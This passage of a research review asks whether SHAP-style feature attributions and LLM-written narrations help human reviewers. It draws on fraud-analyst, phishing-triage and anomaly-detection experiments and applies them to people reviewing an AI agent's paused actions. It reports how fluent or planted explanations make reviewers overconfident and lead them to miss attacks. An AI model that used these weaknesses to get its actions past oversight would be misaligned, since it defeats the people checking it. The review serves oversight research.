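| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the two worst groups learned very little. Accuracy clearly fell between 85% and 70% but did not change meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 0.066 lower, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017, so the true effect could be zero or about three extra mistakes in 20 curves.

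Even perfect highlights helped only some people. In the best group, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while others stayed near chance. In the two worst groups, nobody got more than 15 right.

People's own sense of how they had done fell much less. In the best group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. About 38 people in those two lower groups felt they understood the AI, though none of them could predict it more than 15 times in 20. Such ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the best group and mostly not at all in the others. A reviewer's feeling of understanding is therefore least informative when the attribution is wrong and the reviewer most needs it.

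Good predictions didn't prove understanding either. Of the 23 strong predictors in the best group, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlights, not the curve beneath them. A reviewer might similarly repeat the top of the list without looking at the tool call.

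The experiment differs from the review of a paused export in several ways. The curves were synthetic and unlabeled, the simulated AI was always right, and nobody had a real decision to make. Every group saw highlights, so the results can't show whether poor highlights are worse than none. Baer and colleagues also chose curves because people have no opinions about them, but a reviewer knows what "records read" means and has opinions about it.

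### Reasons with nothing in them

In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. Some requests came with the reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. This empty, or "placebic", reason worked about as well as a real one when the job was small, but it didn't help when the job was large. The large-job result gives some hope for the export, because a reviewer who sees that a lot is at stake may look harder at the reason.

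Eiband, Buschek and Krémer (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a program that recommends food. Thirty people in three groups got a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones, but with about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

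Later work supports part of the idea. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen had people solve chess puzzles with a program's help. People were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, although the useful ones led to higher scores. But empty explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, which was the comparison behind the photocopier result. Their follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), again found equal satisfaction (the test for equivalence only just passed, at p = 0.048) and better performance only with useful explanations. Valerie Folkes described her earlier study as a "partial replication" of the photocopier experiment, and the research as a whole also supports that experiment only in part. People often rate empty and useful reasons similarly, but there is little evidence that an empty reason works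 better than none.

People can also give too much weight to reasons with real content. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew something important that the AI did not, and the researchers told them so. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning, 81.3% of the time for a brief version and 81.7% for an extensive one, compared with 77.3% without it. Similarly, a reviewer who took the manager's phone call about the export knows something the detector does not, and a list of attributions might lead the reviewer to give that knowledge less weight.

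### How people read the bars

Attributions usually appear as bar charts. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted an AI's decisions, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Each case had five features.

Some charts had signed bars, like those for Shapley values, that counted towards one answer or the other. All the students read these by roughly adding up the bars. They often looked only at the longest ones unless the result was close. One student went by which colour there was more of.

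Adding up Shapley values is a sound way to predict a model's output, but it can't show whether the values are faithful, because an unfaithful set may have the same total as a faithful one.

Other charts had no negative bars, as with Local-DIFFI and ExIFFI, so readers had to work out which way each feature pushed. Some students did this and then added up the bars. Others recalled past cases with similar values for the most important features. A few treated the importance figures as the features' values and looked for rules such as "if vinegar taint matters more than alcohol, it is type 1". Such a rule fails because a feature's importance depends on its value in each case.

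Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran a larger online experiment with 335 people and built a computer model (also called CoAX) to infer how each person was reasoning. With the unsigned charts, the model matched 22% to 35% of sessions to a strategy that ignores the explanation. The inference is uncertain, partly because the model included only strategies the students had used, plus random guessing. A small neural network also fitted readers of signed charts better, scoring 21.3 against CoAX's 25.7 on a measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better.

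In the experiment, people who had practised with either kind of attribution chart generally predicted the AI better after the charts were removed than people who had never seen one. But these participants had passed a comprehension test after a tutorial, and another 165 people had not. A company should therefore expect to train its reviewers before giving them such charts.

### Turning the bars into prose

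If charts are hard to read, a language model could put them into words. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The system looks for money mules, whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. Unlike an isolation forest, its detector learned from labelled cases. It uses 280 features, and TreeSHAP divides each customer's score among them. A language model then receives the ten largest shares, positive or negative, along with those ten features' values.

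The prompt tells the model to cite only those ten features and not to speculate. The model must return red flags in a fixed format and name the features behind each one. Staff periodically rate the texts.

These rules let an analyst trace each red flag back to a feature, and a program could reject any text that cites a feature outside the permitted ten. But a text that cites only permitted features can still be wrong about them. When Zhang and colleagues tried three language models on 20 alerts, the most common faults were exaggerated SHAP values, sometimes ten times too large, and misreadings of the ratio between money coming in and going out. The bank could prevent the exaggerated values by having ordinary software insert the numbers. Misreadings of the ratio are harder to catch because they are mistakes about what it means.

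The rules also failed to prevent speculation. One published example describes a customer who has five accounts and "has been around" for over 32 years, and includes a suggestion that someone may be trying to use established accounts illicitly. SHAP values contain no information about intent. The 32 years may even be the customer's age, because days since birth was the detector's most important feature overall.

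All 20 test alerts were confirmed mules, so the test could not show what the model writes about an innocent customer. The prompt requires red flags whether or not the customer is innocent. In the retailer example, a model with these instructions would probably list the same red flags for the manager's export as for the thief's, because the ban on other evidence also prevents it from using the manager's request.

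Periodic review can improve future prompts, but it doesn't help an analyst who is already reading a faulty text. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a fluent but unfaithful text may mislead people more than no explanation would. They recommend a verification step in addition to restricted prompts and fixed formats.

The bank's analysts reported that the texts took less effort to read than SHAP charts and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. The share of alerts they confirmed as mules rose from 61% to 89%, but the new detector had replaced a set of fixed rules, and that change could account for the whole rise. The analysts could also see the texts when they confirmed alerts, so a persuasive text could raise that share even if it was wrong.

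### Prose against charts

Controlled experiments on such texts have had mixed results. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales, and people with the least experience of such charts gained most. They didn't test whether anyone's understanding was correct, and given the results of Baer and colleagues, higher perceived understanding is weak evidence that people actually understood more.

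The best evidence for prose explanations comes from a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that general users in that experiment found stories written from SHAP values more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. It also reports that their objective understanding of the model's reasoning tended to improve greatly, while their agreement with the model did not change.

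Marusich and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 people, who predicted incomes or exam results with help from a language model. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw a prose explanation that the model wrote without SHAP values. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, including the wrong ones, and did not make their decisions more accurate. Neutral wording increased reliance the most, so a company can't make its explanations safe just by keeping the tone neutral. Wording that tried extremely hard to persuade had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

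Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of forecasts made from unusual inputs, the kind that matter most to an anomaly detector. Their system forecast a household's electricity use, and a language model described the SHAP values behind each forecast. They then corrupted the inputs so that winter weeks followed implausibly low consumption and summer weeks followed implausibly high consumption. Judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw the data and SHAP values, but only 15% when they also saw the text. The text had described the corrupted SHAP values faithfully and made them sound sensible.

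The judges were two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result is a reason for caution about human readers but doesn't measure how they judge explanations. It also shows how a faithful text can do harm. A description of the export might explain smoothly how each feature contributed without mentioning that 4,000 records lie far outside anything the detector has seen. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing the reader a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text.

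A simpler option is to fill in a fixed sentence. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a template to explain language models' answers to questions about a passage. The template named the sentence in the passage that had influenced the answer most. This made another language model 10 to 17 percentage points better at predicting the first model's answers to new questions. The gain was only about 2 points when a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence as fluent prose. No people took part in this study either, and quoting a sentence from a passage is different from reporting a record count. Still, a template can easily produce a line such as "Records read: 4,000; largest previous export: 900" without adding made-up details.

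### What people do notice

People do reject some poor explanations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), Papenmeier and colleagues paired classifiers of different quality with faithful explanations, random ones or none. Explanations never raised the trust people reported, and they lowered it for the best classifier. People distrusted the worst classifier whatever the explanation. With the middling classifier, people's behaviour showed the most trust with faithful explanations and the most mistrust with random ones.

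In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues used plausible but unfaithful explanations in a task that asked people whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants leaned towards their own intuition, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave such an explanation. However, most people can form an opinion about a song without help, but not about an isolation forest's path lengths.

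These findings are compatible with the others if people judge an explanation by what they expect, since they can't compare it with the system. Random explanations tend to look like nonsense, so people notice them. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of its actual accuracy. A reviewer who judges by expectation could therefore lose trust in a good detector when a faithful list puts the hour at the top.

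Inaccurate explanations can convince experts too. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested misleading explanations of a classifier in a study of 41 domain experts. The experts' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and the misleading versions led them to trust a classifier they otherwise found untrustworthy. Checking for race and gender was sensible, but the misleading explanations didn't accurately show how the classifier used them. A reviewer of the export who expects to see the record count at the top of the list can be misled in the same way, because an unfaithful list that puts it there will pass the check.

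## Do attributions improve analysts' decisions?

To test whether attributions are useful, a study has to compare people who see the score and its attributions with people who see only the score. If the comparison group has no help at all, the score may account for the whole gain. In 2018, Scott Lundberg and colleagues tested a system that warns of low blood oxygen during surgery. Five anaesthesiologists did better with the system's predictions and SHAP values than with their own judgement. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* that nobody tested the anaesthesiologists with the predictions alone, so the result is not evidence that the SHAP values helped.

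Most experiments that make the right comparison explain a classifier trained on labelled cases, often of fraud. Its score estimates how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent, not how unusual it is. Attribution lists for the two kinds of score look alike and take similar effort to read, so findings about reading time and confidence should carry over fairly well. Findings about accuracy carry over less directly. A long bar for a fraud model means that the feature's value was associated with fraud in the past, while a long bar for an isolation forest means only that the value is rare, which is weaker evidence that something is wrong. But a reviewer who sees only an anomaly score has little idea what to look for, so a list adds more information. No published experiment seems to show which difference matters more.

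### Experts who found the lists helpful

The study closest to the review of anomalies used warranty claims from a car manufacturer that wanted to find fraud and errors in them. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder on 15,000 claims with 1,000 features each, and gave the company's experts the 114 most anomalous claims. Each claim came with a table of the features that the autoencoder had reconstructed worst. For each of these, the table showed in red the other features that had pushed the reconstructed value away from the real one, and in blue those that had pulled it closer.

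An invented prescription for a large amount of painkillers illustrates the method. The patient is 30, has no other illnesses and had another prescription five days earlier, all of which make the amount look too high. A recent car accident makes it look more reasonable.

The experts decided which claims to inspect further. Four of them said in interviews that the tables gave them a clear place to start and helped more with complicated claims than with easy ones. The experts needed a day to get used to the format. In over 85% of the claims, the first one to three features in the explanation accounted for the anomaly.

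A short list could save a lot of work when there are 1,000 features to search, far more than it would for the five columns of the 4,000-record export. But Antwarg and colleagues did not compare the experts' decisions with and without the tables. They also say the company needed explanations to convince its experts that the anomalies were correct, but a table could make a false alarm convincing too.

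*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) included a condition with the score alone. The researchers worked with an online retailer whose fraud model, a type of random forest, leaves uncertain transactions to human analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 of these transactions, about half of them fraudulent. At first they saw only the transaction's details, then also the score, and finally also a list of six of the 111 features. The lists came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which credits each feature with the changes in the model's output at splits on that feature. They showed features that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green.

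| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate transactions blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| With score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

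Adding SHAP to the score raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points and made each decision take about one second longer. Jesus and colleagues report that the accuracy gain was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were. If the gain were real, it would meet the definition of usable. However, the analysts did best without the model. With the score alone, they did no better than chance, so the SHAP lists may only have offset some of the harm from showing the score.

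### People who noticed more but decided no better

In an earlier experiment, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy tested SHAP on a task much like a reviewer's (*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, 2019). They asked 159 participants, mainly students, not professional analysts, to sort a classifier's alerts into true and false alarms.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw ten alerts twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. Weerts and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and concluded that the true difference was under five percentage points. The students reported about the same mental effort with and without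 SHAP.

However, the design made a small difference likely, because the students had already answered each alert before they saw its SHAP values, and many may have kept their first answer. The second experiment avoided this by showing each person half the alerts with SHAP and half without. Its 57 participants judged predictions about school grades, and again SHAP made no significant difference. But that result is much less precise, as it is compatible with SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer and with SHAP multiplying them by 2.6.

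The lists did change what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. Weerts and colleagues found no case in which people overlooked a feature because they had seen a list. In the first experiment, participants judged the lists by plausibility. Those who found a list intuitive took it as evidence that the prediction was right, and those who found it odd typically adjusted the model's confidence score mentally.

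### The same analysts at a realistic fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the retailer experiment in a setting closer to the analysts' normal work. The same three analysts reviewed transactions they had not seen. This time about 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, which is the real rate among those the model leaves to analysts. The analysts could escalate a case to a senior colleague as well as approve or reject it. They reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions.

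Two of the conditions used fake explanations. One listed a random selection of the model's features, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. If real attributions help because of what they contain, analysts should do better with them than with either kind of fake.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because a missed fraud costs the retailer more than a blocked customer. They estimated that approving a fraud costs three times the transaction's value. Blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value, since half of those customers would not pay another way and a tenth would take their future business elsewhere. The share of revenue lost is then

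(0.8 × value of legitimate purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

The 4 in the denominator represents the purchase itself plus future purchases worth three times as much. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 transactions of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. If the analyst blocks 10 legitimate transactions and approves 8 fraudulent ones, the loss is ($800 + $2,400) / $34,000, or 9.4%.

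| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| With score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
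| With score and random list | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With score and irrelevant list | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding TreeSHAP attributions barely changed accuracy and slowed decisions by a statistically significant 16 seconds. Compared with the score alone, no real explanation method significantly changed the revenue lost, the accuracy or the escalation rate. The attributions therefore did not meet the definition of usable.

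The times include a ten-minute penalty for every escalated case. Without it, the averages would be about 44 seconds for the transaction alone, 38 with the score and 48 with TreeSHAP. The score therefore saved time mostly because analysts escalated fewer cases, while TreeSHAP added time mostly because they spent longer working on each case.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because an analyst who approved everything would have scored about 85%, higher than the accuracy in any row of the table. More worryingly, analysts caught 49.3% of frauds with the score alone and 38.4% with TreeSHAP, which amounts to about eight more missed frauds out of 75. That difference was not significant either, but analysts caught a smaller share with every kind of list than with the score alone.

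The fake lists did about as well as the real ones on revenue and accuracy. The analysts could tell something was wrong with the fakes. They rated the quality of their information lower than when they saw the transaction alone, although they had the same details plus the score. Yet they did not escalate more cases. They caught the smallest share of frauds with the irrelevant lists, so those lists may have done harm.

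### Why the two fraud experiments disagree

An obvious possible explanation is the share of fraudulent transactions, which fell from about half in 2021 to 15% in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that accuracy means something different when the share of fraud changes. We can remove that difference by using the published error rates to calculate what the accuracy in 2021 would have been if 15% of the transactions had been fraudulent.

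| What the analysts saw | 2021 experiment, recalculated for 15% fraud | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| With score | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With score and SHAP | 79.5% | 81.9% |

SHAP still beats the score alone by about seven points in the recalculated figures, so the arithmetic of the mixture does not explain why the two experiments' results differ. Results for the transaction alone were nearly the same in both experiments, and results for SHAP were roughly similar, but analysts with the score alone did badly in 2021 and well in 2022. SHAP may have looked good in 2021 mainly because it followed an unusually poor set of decisions.

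Chance could account for some of this, since the 2021 analysts reviewed only 200 transactions with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that expectations also mattered, because analysts who are used to seeing mostly honest customers may judge badly when half the cases are frauds. By 2022 the analysts had also taken part in one experiment with the scores and lists.

The 2022 result has its own weaknesses. Three people cannot represent analysts in general, even if they were all the analysts the organisation had for this work. They went through the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the transaction alone, then the score, then TreeSHAP as the first of the lists, with the fake lists at the end. Some of the improvement with the score may therefore be practice, and the analysts may have learned to ignore the lists before they reached the fakes. Practice doesn't explain why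 they slowed down when TreeSHAP appeared, although unfamiliarity might. At least some of them also checked the values in the lists more carefully than they might have in normal work.

Which cases reviewers see also matters for anomaly detection. The retailer's system automatically approved transactions with low scores and rejected those with high scores, so the analysts mostly saw transactions for which the model's predictions were uncertain. A system that pauses an agent's most unusual actions sends its reviewer the cases with the highest scores. One feature could stand out more clearly in the attributions for those cases, but the experiment has no data on them.

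Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, investigated why the lists had not helped. They trained random forests to do the analysts' job with the same information. A forest that received the transaction and the score lost 9.7% of revenue, and one that also received the TreeSHAP list lost 8.1%. The margins of error overlapped widely, so the list added no measurable information about which transactions were fraudulent. That fits the proof by Guo and colleagues about ideal reasoners, though a person who can't take in 112 features at once might still benefit from the list.

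Martin and colleagues also tested a forest that saw only the score and the six-feature TreeSHAP list. It lost 9.7%, not measurably worse than when it also had the transaction. Analysts might therefore save time if they saw the list instead of the full transaction. In the experiments with people, the list was always shown in addition to the transaction. Martin and colleagues did not test the shorter display on analysts, and analysts told them that all features matter about equally when a transaction is legitimate.

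### More confidence with the same accuracy

In the 2022 experiment, analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. Analysts were most confident with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, though that loss was not significantly larger than the others.

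*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger experiment. It compared decisions made without an explanation to decisions made with eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in what replaces an unknown feature. The 37 participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about card fraud, credit, income and health risks during pregnancy. The screen showed the model's score, a chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high".

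None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Depending on the version, the estimated odds of a correct decision with the explanation were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without it. But the margins of error are wide, and the best version's true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit or a small harm remains possible.

The explanations had a clearer effect on confidence. Three versions significantly raised the odds of a higher confidence rating, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. If people were strongly confident in half of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. The three versions use average values, counterfactual cases or similar past cases as their background. The marginal version, the kind that interventional TreeSHAP computes, had an odds ratio of only 1.11, which could easily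 be due to chance.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the attributions quickly, then checked the results against a slower calculation. The top feature matched in 80% of cases for the marginal version, 63% for the version based on similar cases, and 53% for the counterfactual version. The two versions that raised confidence most were therefore also the ones that most often had the wrong feature at the top. These match rates are averages over several tasks, and they don't show that the errors caused the confidence, but they do show that confidence is no sign of a correct list. Baer and colleagues similarly found that people still felt they understood when they no longer did.

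Automated tests of explanation quality didn't predict people's reactions either. Explanations that scored well on tests that remove and restore features, the kind Diop used, were no clearer to participants. Participants were also less confident when the attribution was concentrated on fewer features, although designers usually assume that short explanations are easier to use.

Higher confidence does harm only when it changes what people do, such as when someone abandons a correct judgement to follow a wrong prediction or stops asking for a second opinion. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured changes of mind directly. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, both before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half of the participants also saw SHAP values. The AI was right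 only half the time because Matschak and colleagues had tampered with its inputs.

On average, each person made about one harmful switch in the twelve tasks, dropping a correct answer for a wrong recommendation, and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations affect harmful switches in two opposing ways. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to make them, other things being equal. But they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes went with more harmful switches. The second effect was larger.

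That chain of effects is weaker evidence than the experiment's size suggests. The experiment makes harm from explanations plausible but doesn't firmly establish it. Matschak and colleagues randomized who saw SHAP values, but they only measured trust and the sense of responsibility, using a survey after the tasks. Someone who had followed the AI several times might justify those choices by reporting that they trusted it. The direct correlation between seeing SHAP values and making harmful switches was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over twelve cars. Chance alone could produce that correlation in a sample of 200.

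Overreliance would also look different in the review of agent actions, because an anomaly score, unlike the output of a fraud or price model, isn't a recommended answer. Reviewers who treat every flag as a recommendation to block would err mostly by blocking harmless actions. An attribution that emphasizes how rare an action is could encourage them to treat flags this way.

### The average over many experiments

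Pooling experiments can reveal a small benefit that a single experiment might miss. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between predefined answers. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations of people's performance.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
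| AI with explanations against AI alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

The first row shows the larger effect, but it combines the benefit of the explanation with the benefit of the prediction. An effect of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with an explained prediction would do better than a randomly chosen person without help about 64% of the time, where 50% means no benefit. An effect of 0.09 means that someone with an explained prediction would do better than someone with only the prediction about 52.5% of the time.

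Even that estimate may be too high. The effect was largest, at 0.28, in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because the researchers had excluded many participants from the analysis. In the most careful studies, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Feature attributions had a slightly larger effect than explanations by example or by counterfactual, but the differences were not significant.

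Haag left out experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of help, because practice in one condition can affect the next. That rule excludes designs like the retailer's, so the meta-analysis is largely separate evidence for a similar conclusion. It measures accuracy but not time, so an attribution that let people reach the same decisions in half the time would show no benefit, even though it would be very useful to a reviewer with 108 flags to get through.

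The experiments also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Chance doesn't account for about half of the variation in the second row, and most of that half came from a few unusual results. A theory of when an explanation should help makes these differences easier to understand.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) propose that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. For example, if a program draws a route out of a maze, anyone can check that the route reaches the exit without knowing how the program found it. Fok and Weld argue that for most decisions people make with AI advice, no method of explanation allows such a check, which would explain the disappointing results of many experiments.

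Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested a closely related idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They assume that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort and risk of accepting it. In five experiments with 731 people, they varied how hard the mazes were, how hard the explanations were to follow and how much money was at stake. All three affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard but the route drawn as an explanation was easy to trace. They made little difference when the maze was easy, because people could check the answer without them.

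Fraud attributions don't offer this kind of check. A list may show that the shipping address raised the score, but the analyst still has to find out whether the buyer owns the card. In interviews after the 2022 experiment, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify against other parts of the transaction or their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been. One analyst double-checked the lists and expected to get faster as trust in them grew. Another gave up on lists that made no sense and worked faster as a result.

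Meeting the analysts' first request might not solve the main problem. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that the values listed for the export are correct and still not know whether anyone had authorised it.

An attribution can make the answer quicker to check only if it helps the reviewer pick the right next step. Suppose a flagged action has five possible explanations, each takes a minute to check, and only one of the checks would settle the case. A reviewer who tries them in random order needs three minutes on average. Now suppose the reviewer spends ten seconds reading an attribution, roughly the extra working time per case with TreeSHAP in the fraud experiment, then starts with the check that the top feature suggests and tries the rest in random order. The average falls to 130 seconds if the first check is the right one 60% of the time, but rises to 190 seconds if it is right only 20%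 of the time, which is no better than chance. To save any time, the attribution has to lead to the right check in more than about 27% of cases.

When a rule already specifies the check, such as looking up an address in the register of storage addresses, the ten seconds spent reading the attributions are wasted. The warranty experts had 1,000 features and no obvious place to start, so they had much more to gain from a list of attributions than the fraud analysts, who already knew where to look.

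## What helps reviewers of security alerts and agent actions?

There seems to be no published experiment in which reviewers of agent actions saw how much each feature contributed to an anomaly score. Evidence on human oversight of AI is limited in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most of the work as either conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks. A few projects come close to such an experiment, but none compared reviewers' decisions with and without attributions.

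*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents an anomaly detector for teams of agents. Autoencoders score each run from its token counts, running times and text. A language model then names the likely type of failure and the agent that caused it. Three experts rated these written explanations 7.3 out of 10 on average, but they also saw the correct labels, which a reviewer deciding on a paused call doesn't have. The explanations also don't divide the score among features.

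*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) applies SHAP to payments made by AI agents. But its model was trained on labelled fraud, and the paper uses the attributions to describe the model, not to help someone decide about a payment.

The closest system in use is CrowdStrike's detector for abuse of its security platform, which watches people rather than agents. An isolation forest scores their actions, and investigators see the top ten SHAP features. According to *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, investigators reviewed 173 of its alerts in a five-month trial and found 23 cases of real abuse (13.3%), compared with 71 in 1,925 alerts from the older rules (3.7%). The trial compared two ways of raising alerts, and the new alerts came with explanations, so the results don't show how investigators would have done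 without them.

The explanations did help the people who maintain the detector. Investigators noticed that certain features kept turning up in false alarms, and the developers changed or removed them. CrowdStrike also had its investigators rank features from "Somewhat Good" to "Extremely Bad". The anomaly score measures only rarity, and a rare VPN can be harmless, so CrowdStrike combines the score with these rankings to judge whether the rarity suggests harm.

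### Security alerts

Security analysts, like reviewers of agent actions, work through a queue of mostly harmless alerts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. Each of 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the emails the agent considered malicious before the rest, and also saw its verdicts, short explanations and a note on how often its verdicts were right. The other 59 got the same order but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

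Bono calculated that analysts could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent if they read only the emails it considered malicious and all its verdicts were correct. The factor falls to 3.1 when the verdicts are less accurate and more emails are malicious. Depending on the assumptions, 78% to 87% of the gain came from skipping emails the agent didn't consider malicious, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations. An anomaly score alone can put the most unusual actions first, so a team might get most of a detector's benefit before adding explanations.

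When analysts went through the whole queue, the group with verdicts took about 50 minutes and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes.)

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email with a "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict, each with an explanation supporting the false verdict. The table shows how often the analysts' own judgement matched the agent's verdict.

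| Email | Agent's verdict | Control group, which saw no verdict | Group with verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the last two rows were significant. Analysts stayed sceptical when the agent flagged an email as malicious, but less so when it cleared one. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed the planted attack, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the control group.

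Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent has cleared, since they will probably agree with it anyway. That makes sense only if the agent rarely clears an attack. The trial also can't show whether the verdict or the explanation reassured the analysts. A list of attributions could also reassure reviewers, for example by showing that the hour and the session length made an export look more ordinary, but it is unknown whether this happens.

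In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) showed people SHAP charts. Their assistant learns from earlier investigations which groups of features, such as packet counts, help to classify a network alert. In simulations, its suggestions raised F1 by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on another. The simulated analysts were programs that adopted a suggestion whenever it raised their confidence, so those gains aren't evidence of how people read a chart.

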